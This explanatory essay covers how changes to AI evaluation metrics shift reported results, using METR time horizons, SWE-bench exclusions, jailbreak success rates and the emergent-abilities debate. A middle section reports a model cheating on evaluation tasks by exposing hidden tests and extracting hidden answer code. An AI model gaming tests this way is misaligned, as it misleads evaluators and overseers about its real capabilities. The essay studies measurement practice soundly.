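# Redefining an Evaluation Metric Between Versions: When It Is Legitimate and When It Moves the Goalposts

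## What a metric is made of and what counts as changing it

An AI evaluation gives a model a set of tasks, checks what the model did, and reduces the outcome to a number, such as 60% of the tasks solved. The metric is the full rule for turning the raw runs into that number. It defines what counts as a success, what total the successes are divided by, which runs are left out, and how several attempts combine into one score. Evaluators often change these rules. They drop a task whose answer key was wrong, stop counting crashed runs, replace the grader, or change the score a model has to reach. A redefinition is any change to a metric between two versions of an experiment that could change the reported number.

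Many redefinitions are ordinary maintenance. The charge of moving the goalposts applies when people tie a claim or promise to a criterion, learn the result, then replace the criterion and treat the new result as an answer to the original question.

### One hundred runs, several scores

Suppose a developer tests how well a model fixes software bugs by letting it try each of 50 bugs twice, for a total of 100 runs. Sixty runs end with a working fix, 20 end with a fix that does not work, and 20 crash without producing one. If crashed runs count as failures, the score is 60 out of 100, or 60%. If the developer leaves them out, it is 60 out of 80, or 75%. The developer could also repeat the crashed runs until they finish, which would give a score between 60% and 80%, depending on how many of the repeats succeed. The score therefore depends on how the developer decides to treat crashes, which is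 one of several decisions that go into the metric.

| Part of the metric | What it settles | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The property the evaluator wants to capture | Skill at fixing bugs |
| Estimand | The exact quantity to estimate, defined before anyone considers the data | The chance that one attempt at a bug of this sort succeeds |
| Task set | The problems the model faces | 50 bugs |
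| Judge | Who or what decides whether a response is a success | A program that tests each fix |
| Numerator | The successes | 60 runs |
| Exclusion rule | Which runs stay out of the total | Crashed runs, or none |
| Denominator | The total over which the rate runs | 80 or 100 |
| Aggregation | How several attempts combine | The average over all attempts |
| Pass threshold | The score at which the verdict changes | 70%, say |

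With a threshold of 70%, the same model fails under one exclusion rule and passes under the other.

### Construct and estimand

Nobody can observe a construct directly, so evaluators choose tasks to stand in for it. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and broke each into a phenomenon (the paper's word for the construct), a task, a scoring rule and a claim. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to school math word problems, and the scoring rule is an exact match with the stored answer. Of the benchmark papers, 78.2% defined their phenomenon, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested; "harmlessness" is a typical case. Revisions are hard to check when people disagree about what harmlessness is, because a reviser can present almost any new scoring rule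 as a better measure of it.

The estimand is narrower. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines it as the specific quantity a study aims to estimate, chosen before data collection. In a trial of an AI tool, the effect of offering people the tool and the effect on those who used it are different estimands. A researcher who has committed to neither can look at the data and report whichever came out better, which raises the risk of a false positive. Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart's *What Is Your Estimand?* (2021) similarly argues that quantitative researchers in general should state the target in terms that "exist outside of any statistical model".

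Even a plain accuracy score can estimate either of two quantities. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 notice from the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly these questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. The two estimates come out close together, but the margin of error is larger for generalized accuracy because the benchmark contains only a selection of those questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population. A score reported only as "60%" doesn't show which accuracy it estimates, and only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results.

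The choice of target also determines whether changing the tasks changes what is being measured. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), a paper on measuring visibility in AI-generated answers, distinguishes two cases. If researchers defined an outside population in advance, a new sample changes the estimate and perhaps its bias, but not necessarily the estimand. If the sample and its weights are themselves the population under study, changing the weights changes the target. For example, a developer who set out to measure bug fixing in open-source Python projects can swap ten bugs for ten others from the same source and still be estimating the same thing, but a developer who defined the target as these 50 bugs cannot.

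An estimand should also specify how crashes are treated. Researchers face the same problem in drug trials when patients stop treatment, switch to another drug or die. Under guidance published by the FDA, the US drug regulator, the description of an estimand should reflect how the clinical question treats such events. In the bug-fixing example, 60% estimates how often the model and its equipment together produce a fix. The 75% is closer to how often they produce a fix when the equipment works, but only if the crashes were unrelated to the model and to the difficulty of the bugs.

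### From runs to a rate

Every score is calculated from a table with one row for each system, one column for each task, and a result in each cell. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, call this table the response matrix and point out that evaluators must choose what counts as a row. In a question-and-answer test, each row is a model, but in a test of agents, which carry out many steps with tools, each row is a model together with its scaffold, the software that runs the model and gives it those tools. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, found that switching only the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, changed the score by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model. Two developers who report a SWE-bench score for the same model may therefore have tested different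 systems.

Some cells in a table of results by model and problem may be empty. LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems that grows over time, has 1,055 problems and 72 models in the version that Truong and Koyejo describe. Only 88.8% of the cells hold a result, because older models were tested on earlier sets of 713 or 880 problems. According to Epoch AI, trouble with the computing infrastructure led OpenAI to run only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini.

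Software needs a rule for such cases. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation program Inspect, gives an example with four tasks. The model gets one right and one wrong. On the third, the scoring code hits an error, and on the fourth, a second model acting as judge returns a verdict the software cannot read. Inspect leaves out the last two and reports an accuracy of one half. If the error on the third task had occurred earlier, while the model was still working, the evaluator could have had Inspect score the unfinished work. A failing score for that work would have lowered the accuracy to one third. The treatment depends on whose output failed, so an unreadable answer from the model under test counts as wrong, while an unreadable verdict from the judge is left out of the denominator.

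Repeating failed runs can also distort a score. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* warns that if a bug affects only certain kinds of input, those inputs get extra attempts and may succeed more often for that reason alone. Epoch AI uses two policies for different purposes, neither of which is correct in general. For its public results page, it makes sure that no errors remain before it reports a score, except in pathological cases. When it compared the companies that host models, it retried each task up to three times and then scored any remaining error as a failure, because unreliable hosting was part of what it wanted to measure.

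Aggregation can change a score even more than exclusion. Suppose the same 60 successes came from two attempts at each of 50 bugs. If the model fixed 30 bugs on both attempts and never fixed the other 20, the score is 60% whether the developer averages the attempts, counts a bug as solved after any success, or requires success both times. If the model fixed 10 bugs twice and 40 bugs once, the average is still 60%, but counting any success gives 100% and requiring two gives 20%. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, notes that the method of aggregation "affects what is being measured". This also applies to attack success rates, which record how often attempts to defeat a model's safeguards work.

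### Four kinds of change

The mildest kind of redefinition corrects an error in how a metric is calculated without changing the metric itself. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes a time horizon for each model, which is how long humans take to complete tasks that the model completes at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR calculates it by fitting a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes how the fitting procedure had included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow, which tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones. METR removed the penalty in March 2026, which cut recent models' results by up to 20%. Calling the penalty an error assumes that the calculation was supposed to follow a rule and didn't. If METR had chosen the penalty on purpose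 and made it part of its stated method, removing it would have changed the metric.

A metric can change while the construct it measures stays the same. In the same analysis, METR tried other reasonable curve shapes, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. It also tried excluding publicly available tasks, which lowered the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. All these versions are meant to measure the length of task a model can handle, and METR treats them as defensible alternatives to its method. Both changes shifted the results more than the bug fix did, so the size of a shift is a poor guide to what kind of change caused it.

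Sometimes the construct changes. MMLU, a test from 2020, measures a model's knowledge with multiple-choice questions across many subjects. Its successor, MMLU-Pro, has more questions that require reasoning and offers ten options per question instead of four (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, 2026). Blind guessing therefore scores 10% instead of 25%. A model that scores lower on MMLU-Pro than its predecessor did on MMLU does not necessarily know less. The construct can also change while the test stays the same. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the release announcements that Baack and colleagues examined presented it that way. Others presented it as a test of reasoning, and xAI changed its label from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Relabelling a test does not change its scores,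 so it is not a redefinition, but it changes the claim that the scores support.

The last kind leaves the runs and the score alone and moves the threshold at which they produce a verdict. If the developer in the example lowers the pass mark from 70% to 60%, a model with 60 successes in 100 runs goes from fail to pass. Where the verdict is all that the developer publishes, it is in effect the reported number, with two possible values. A success rate can play a similar part inside a metric. From one fitted curve, with h the 50% horizon and β the steepness, METR reads off the horizon at any success rate p as

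h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

which at 80% comes to h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6 the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon only a little over one. The two can also respond in opposite directions to the same revision. When METR altered the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon almost doubled. Whether that counts as better or worse news about the model depends on which threshold the reader had been watching.

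Version numbers show some of these distinctions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends a numbering scheme that separates bug fixes, adjustments and significant design changes. It also asks evaluators who refine a protocol to record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. A pass mark is often set in a company policy or a contract rather than in the evaluation code, so these version numbers would not show a change to it.

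### How often the measures change

The benchmarks used to present AI models change constantly from one release to the next. Baack and colleagues collected the benchmarks that 11 major developers highlighted when they announced models in 2025, and found 231 across 139 releases. Of these, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most frequent, a mathematics test called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most frequent appeared in 16.0%. Developers had created 36 of the benchmarks themselves, wholly or in part, and then used them on their own models.

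These figures measure turnover and fragmentation, which are looser concepts than redefinition, and they are weak evidence of motive. A developer may drop a benchmark because every new model scores near the top, and a benchmark released late in 2025 had few chances to appear twice in a study of that year. The count also misses most changes of the kinds described above, because Baack and colleagues merged variants of a metric under one name unless the logic of the test was fundamentally different. A developer who kept the benchmark and changed the scoring would therefore usually appear consistent. Shared rules that might limit such changes are recent. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on draft guidance until March 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

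Suppose the developer with the 100 runs had promised to release the model only if it scored at least 70%, saw 60%, and then decided to exclude crashed runs, which raised the score to 75%. Whether the new metric is a better measure of the model's skill at fixing bugs depends on the crashes and what caused them. Whether the 75% still counts as a test of the model against the promise is a separate question, because the developer already knew about the 60% and might never have looked into the crashes if the score had been 72%. The answer depends on what the developer knew at the time and whether anything had fixed the exclusion rule beforehand, such as a preregistration (a time-stamped plan of metrics and analyses).

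## How denominators and exclusion rules change a result

In June 2026, METR faced a harder version of the crashed-run problem when it tested OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on its time horizon tasks. The result depended heavily on how METR treated the runs in which Sol cheated. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed the hidden tests used for grading. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold.

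| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Question the figure answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | How long are the tasks that Sol completes within the rules half the time? |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | How long are they if only the runs without cheating count? |
| Score as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | How long are the tasks on which Sol gets a passing grade by any means half the time? |

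Many readers will also want to know how well Sol would do if it could not cheat. Each way of scoring or discarding the cheating runs gives an estimate of this only under an assumption. Scoring them as failures assumes that Sol would have failed them all without cheating, and scoring them as successes assumes that it would have passed them all. Discarding them assumes that it would have done about as well as it did in the other runs on similar tasks.

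Discarding the runs in which the model cheated gave a very uncertain figure, though it may seem neutral because it neither rewards nor penalizes cheating. METR normally runs each task six times. If a model cheats in all six runs, discarding them removes the whole task. METR lost several informative long tasks this way. The technology news site The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks in the suite are 16 hours or longer.

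The long tasks matter because the 50% horizon is the task length at which METR's fitted curve crosses 50%. If Sol nearly always solves a short task, that shows only that the horizon is longer than that task. To locate the horizon, METR also needs tasks that Sol often fails. Without enough of them, the remaining runs were compatible with horizons as different as 13 hours and 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

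Discarding cheating runs can also make the estimated success rate too high if models cheat most on the tasks they cannot solve. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, says recent evidence suggests that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks six times each. Of the 60 runs, it solves 6 within the rules, fails 6 and cheats in 48. Its success rate is 10% if cheating counts as failure, 90% if it counts as success, and 50% if the cheating runs are discarded. If the model cheated because it was stuck, its true success rate is close to 10%, so discarding those runs gives an estimate that is far too high.

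Every way of handling cheating runs, except counting them as successes, also depends on detecting them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff look for more by hand, and several reviewers then decide which runs to rescore. Any cheating run they miss still counts as a success, so even the 11.3-hour figure could overstate what Sol does within the rules.

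### Which figure is cautious

The cautious way to score cheating depends on which mistake would be worse. A company that wants to hand its software work to Sol should worry about overrating the model, so it should score cheating as failure. In a safety decision, underrating the model is the more dangerous mistake, and METR's standard rule could underrate it because that rule gives the lowest figure. Copying an answer doesn't show that Sol couldn't have worked it out.

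There is still a case for the standard rule in safety work. METR wanted to know, among other things, whether Sol could automate AI research, and a model that copies the expected answer has not shown that it can do research. But finding a way to the answer can also take skill, and a model that breaks a task's rules may be harder to control. Evaluators who record such runs only as failures lose this evidence about risk. METR kept it by reporting the cheating separately, as one of several undesirable tendencies.

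Taking the highest figure would be cautious but not very informative. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks, so a result of 270 hours shows little more than that the estimate exceeds that limit.

METR decided that none of the figures was a robust measure of Sol's capabilities, so it turned to scores on other benchmarks, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these, it judged that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks. It concluded that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models.

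That was reasonable, but the evidence is weaker than a direct measurement. An argument from the trend assumes that the new model is not a sudden jump, which is one of the things a safety test should detect. OpenAI, which made the model, supplied the benchmark scores and had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

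Tasks that are too easy, like cheating, can lead METR to rely on other evidence. Earlier that month, METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, hoping to find an upper limit to the model's abilities, but the tasks were not hard enough to show one. In that case too, METR relied partly on the trend and on a small amount of information from the developer.

In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). With more long tasks, METR can lose a few to cheating and have enough left to fit the curve, but it still needs a rule for scoring runs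 in which a model cheats.

METR has also used evidence from inside an AI company, which doesn't depend on how a model behaves on test tasks. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access but later redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outsiders who have the runs can redo an analysis under a different exclusion rule, but they can do little with redacted evidence.

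Exclusion rules can also remove whole models from the record. METR's policy is to publish a time horizon once a model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in. This keeps poor estimates off its chart, but if the most capable models are also the hardest to measure, the chart will tend to leave them out. An argument that a new model is probably "on trend" would then rely on a trend that omits some of the models that matter most.

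### When exclusion is harmless, and how to put bounds on the harm

Leaving cases out does no harm if they would have turned out like the cases that remain. Let m be the share of cases left out, a the success rate among the cases that remain, and b the success rate that the missing cases would have had. The success rate over all cases is

(1 − m) × a + m × b

so the reported rate, a, is too high by m × (a − b). This error is small if few cases are missing or if a and b are close. A power cut that stops runs at random should leave a and b about equal. If runs crash because they use too much memory, and harder tasks need more memory, then b is probably lower than a and the reported score is too high.

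Nobody observes b, but it must lie between 0% and 100%. Setting it to 0% gives the worst case and to 100% the best. The gap between the two is m, so the range is narrow when few cases are missing.

In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified. As with o3 and o4-mini, infrastructure problems limited the score to 477 of the 500 tasks. A score of 74.9% on 477 tasks corresponds to about 357.3 successes.

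- If GPT-5 would have failed all 23 missing tasks, its score on the full benchmark is 357.3 out of 500, or about 71.5%.
- If it would have solved all 23, its score is 380.3 out of 500, or about 76.1%.

Neither extreme is likely. If GPT-5 would have solved between half and nine-tenths of the missing tasks, its full score would be between 73.8% and 75.6%. A difference that small matters mainly when two models are close. Suppose a rival solves 74% of the full benchmark, which is 370 tasks. GPT-5 is ahead only if it would have solved at least 13 of the 23 missing tasks, and we can't tell that from the published score.

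The exclusion matters less when comparing OpenAI's models with one another, because OpenAI had used the same 477 tasks since o3-mini, an earlier model. This also makes it unlikely that OpenAI dropped the other 23 tasks because GPT-5 did badly on them. Comparisons with other companies' models are harder because the companies may use different sets of tasks. For example, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the tasks and Claude 4 on all 500.

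Whether 71.5% would be a fairer score than 74.9% depends, as with the crashed runs, on whether the estimand covers the equipment as well as the model. Even if it covers only the model, the tasks OpenAI left out for a technical reason could still be unusually hard or easy. If a developer names the missing tasks, readers can check how other models did on them. If those models solved them about as often as the rest, b is probably close to a.

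The same arithmetic explains why the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are so far apart. Scoring cheating runs as failures sets b to 0%, and scoring them as successes sets it to 100%. Only 4.6% of the tasks were missing from OpenAI's SWE-bench results, but METR lost every run on some long tasks, so Sol's success rate on those tasks without cheating could have been anything from 0% to 100%. The horizons of 11.3 and 270 hours are only approximate bounds, because the horizon comes from a fitted curve and extra successes on short tasks can lower it.

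For most tasks, METR also excludes failed human attempts. It pays skilled people to attempt each of these tasks and defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the successful completion times. But if some people finish a task in four hours and another gives up after six, the task probably takes a typical expert longer than the mean of the successful times. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that accounting for the failed attempts raised models' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

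The pace of progress was much less sensitive. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time of the time horizon changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An exclusion that makes every horizon too short by the same proportion does not affect how fast the horizons grow, so it can greatly change a claim about what one model can do but barely change a claim about the trend. However, ErnestScribbler points out that if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, the error would depend on task length and the doubling time could change. Testing this would require more data from METR.

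### When participants leave themselves out

OpenAI could count the tasks it had left out, but METR could not tell how much was missing from its research on developer productivity, where the participants decided what to leave out.

METR (2026) has run two experiments on how AI tools affect experienced open-source developers. In both, developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. METR then compared how long the tasks took. The first experiment used data from February to June 2025 and found that AI made developers slower. The second began in August 2025 with newer tools and covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

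| Developers | Effect of AI on the time a task takes | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Second experiment, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second experiment, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

At face value, AI had gone from slowing the returning developers down to speeding them up in less than a year, but both intervals from the second experiment include no effect. METR also had a more serious reason for doubt. More developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part told METR that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

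Leaving out a few such tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take five hours each, with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. If the developer submits only the first nine, the measured effect of AI will be zero. Across all ten tasks, AI would cut the total from 65 hours to 47, a saving of 28%.

Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the tasks that developers submit, because chance decides which of those they do with AI, but it doesn't account for the tasks they hold back. The experiment therefore estimates how much AI helps with tasks that developers are willing to do without it. METR's written rule in both experiments was to let developers choose the tasks and then randomize, but the result covered different tasks because the developers' habits had changed.

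Some tasks also dropped out of the data after random assignment, which can bias even the comparison between submitted tasks. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they were not allowed to use AI, and one finished none of these tasks. If developers gave up on the slowest tasks assigned without AI, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it is.

METR could not calculate best and worst cases the way one can for SWE-bench. The 30% to 50% is the share of developers who held back at least one task, so it does not show what share of the tasks was missing. There is also no limit to how long a task might take, whereas a success rate must fall between 0% and 100%. METR could only judge the likely direction of the error. It thinks the missing developers and tasks were mostly ones where AI would have helped a lot, so the true speedup is probably larger than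 the experiment found.

The pay cut makes the two experiments harder to compare. METR thinks developers held back mainly because they expected more from AI than before, but the lower pay probably contributed. Someone who would do a tedious task without AI for $150 an hour might refuse to do it for $50. The tasks in the two experiments could therefore have differed even if the tools had stayed the same. METR also had trouble measuring time, because some developers worked on something else while waiting for an AI agent to finish.

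For these reasons, METR announced that it would redesign the study and did not present the new figures as a reversal of the old ones. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, partly because of what participants said, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. Others were less careful, and *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, warned readers about claims that METR's new research had shown an 18% productivity boost.

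The direction of the error makes it unlikely that METR was finding fault with its second result to protect its well-known first one. METR argued that the missing tasks made the measured speedup too small, so correcting for them would move the second result further from the first. Its main evidence was that developers had refused to take part or had said they were holding back tasks, which would have been a problem whatever the estimate. METR also published the new estimates and the data, so others can analyze them. The first experiment may have had a milder form of the same problem, since developers chose their own tasks then too.

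METR is considering several new designs, and some of them would change the question. If METR gave everyone the same fixed tasks, developers could not hold any back, but the result would no longer describe the work they choose for themselves. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would reduce the problem of missing tasks, but it would probably drive away more of the developers who refuse to work without AI, and it would make a real effect harder to detect. Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, could keep the original question if developers then submitted the tasks they now hold back.

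## How scoring rules and repeated attempts change a result

Two evaluators can keep the same runs and still report very different rates because they combine the attempts differently or use different judges. Both problems are common in attack success rates, which are used to measure how well a model's safeguards hold. Testers try to get the model to comply with a list of harmful requests and report the share on which they succeed. They use these rates to claim that one model is safer than another, or that a new method of attack works better than an old one.

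Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rates often don't support such claims. They say a comparison is meaningful when the two estimands are comparable and each rate is a valid measurement of its own estimand. Their analogy is a medical study that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Recruiting more patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be unfair.

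### One success in many attempts

Some testers try each request once. Others try it many times and count it as a success if any attempt works. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p and all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, and one success is enough for a request to count, the same attack on the same model would score 1% with one attempt per request and 98% with 392.

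Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method of attack and 0.31 for a rival method on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. For their own method, they generated 392 responses to each request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge. For the rival, they generated one final response per request. The 0.89 is therefore close to an any-success rate, while the 0.31 is a single-attempt rate. Huang and colleagues' method may still be better, but comparing these two rates can't establish that. Chouldechova and colleagues could spot the mismatch because Huang and colleagues described both procedures.

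Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one response as a success. Chu and colleagues, who wrote the requests, had earlier reported success rates on this model of 31% when each request was tried once and 88% for the best of 17 attack methods, which had about 50 attempts. The figures are only roughly comparable because the two teams used different judges and the 83% came from a setting that makes the model's responses unusually random. Even so, a method that gets 50 attempts should be compared with 50 unmodified attempts, because a baseline of one attempt makes almost any method look good.

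As with the 50 bugs, the any-success rate depends on how the successes are spread, so it can't be worked out from the average single-attempt rate alone. When Chouldechova and colleagues made the responses of Llama 2 13B Chat more random, the single-attempt rate stayed near 20% except at the most extreme settings, but the any-success rate over 49 attempts rose. Many requests became less likely to succeed on a given attempt, but fewer had practically no chance, and even a small chance per attempt can make at least one success likely over 49 attempts.

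Neither rule is wrong in itself. The any-success rate suits an attacker who can easily keep trying, and the single-attempt rate suits a service that bans people after a failed attempt. But a tester can raise the reported rate, as Chouldechova and colleagues put it, "simply by moving the proverbial goal posts". Conversely, if a developer allowed 50 attempts per request in one safety report and one in the next, the rate would probably fall even if the model were no safer. Publishing the result of every attempt would let readers calculate both rates, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that many papers don't even define their rate clearly.

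### Errors by the judge

In these tests the judge is usually a program or another AI model, and it makes mistakes. Let a be the true success rate. The judge recognizes some share of the real successes, called the true positive rate (TPR), and mistakes some share of the failures for successes, called the false positive rate (FPR). On average, the measured rate is

TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems are equally safe and a judge is equally accurate on both, yet the systems' measured rates differ by 14 points. The figures in the example imply the following error rates.

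| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

For system B, the calculation is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60. The judge gets a fifth of each system's responses wrong, but most of its errors on system A are successes marked as failures, while most of its errors on system B are failures marked as successes. Reporting that a judge is "80% accurate" therefore doesn't show that it treats two systems alike.

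Testers who know the error rates can rearrange the formula to get the true rate, which is (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). For system B this is (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 50%. To find the error rates, people have to check a sample of responses from each system, which Chouldechova and colleagues say researchers rarely do.

False alarms matter most when real successes are rare, as they should be for a model with good safeguards. If the true success rate is 1%, a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% will produce a measured rate of nearly 6%, and most of the apparent successes will be false alarms. Repeated attempts make this worse. If a judge raises false alarms on 1% of responses and its errors are independent, a request that never really succeeds has a 98% chance of at least one apparent success in 392 attempts. In practice, a judge probably makes the same mistake on similar responses,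 which would lower that figure.

Changing the judge can reverse a ranking. Andriushchenko and colleagues used two judges to score one attack on two of Anthropic's models. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge built on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%. Switching from the first judge to the second between versions of a test would have changed which model looked safer. Rescoring the old responses with the new judge would show the reversal, but only people checking the responses could determine which judge was more accurate.

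People also have to agree on what counts as a success. Chu and colleagues reported attack success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities, which OpenAI's policy restricted. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in this category and concluded that complying with one would clearly break the policy, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Several of the requests only asked whether the model could help with a campaign. A model that answers such a question may have done nothing wrong, so a high success rate in this category is poor evidence of weak safeguards, even if the judge detects compliance accurately.

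### How all-or-nothing scoring can create a jump

A model is more likely to pass a test if one success in several attempts is enough, and less likely to pass if every part of an answer must be right. If a model gets each token (a word or piece of a word) right with probability p, and its errors are independent, the probability that it gets all L tokens of an answer right is p^L. This formula is central to a dispute over whether AI models gain abilities suddenly as they get larger.

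Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. On some tasks, models scored about as well as random guessing up to a certain size and far better beyond it. This worried safety researchers, because a larger model might gain a dangerous ability without warning.

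*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the choice of metric can produce such a jump even if the models improve smoothly. The arithmetic for a ten-token answer is as follows.

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
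| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

The number of wrong tokens falls by one at each step, but most of the gain in fully correct answers comes in the last two steps. A small test exaggerates the effect. A model with a 0.1% chance of a correct answer will probably get none of 100 questions right, so it will seem to lack the ability. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are not independent, but the formula roughly matched the curves they saw.

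"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of metric can make a model's ability seem to jump suddenly with size. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They first rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to change, add or delete to reach the right answer, and the jump became a smooth improvement. When they returned to all-or-nothing scoring but used more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also produced a jump by changing the metric for a family of image models. The models' error fell smoothly with size, but when the researchers counted only images with an error below a chosen cutoff, an ability seemed to appear suddenly.

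Schaeffer and colleagues also found that two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. That share would mean less if most of the tasks used those metrics. The experiments with fixed answers are better evidence, and they leave little doubt that a metric can create a jump. They don't show that every reported jump arose this way, and Schaeffer and colleagues didn't claim that it did.

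### What the smoother metrics missed

Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replied that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 has little point. The blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023) gives the analogy of an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle. The athlete's jump height increases steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Long chains of reasoning are similar, because one wrong step can ruin the result.

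Wei agreed that a smooth metric would be very useful if it helped researchers predict the all-or-nothing score, but had seen no substantial evidence that it could. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo later helped to explain why this prediction is hard. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), they and other researchers tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On one benchmark, the log probability of the correct answer correlated strongly with the computing power used in training (above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. When they measured that probability relative to the other options, the correlation was that strong for only 40%. A model's choice also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. If the probability of the right option rises from 20% to 30%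 while that of a wrong option rises from 10% to 40%, the model switches from a right answer to a wrong one.

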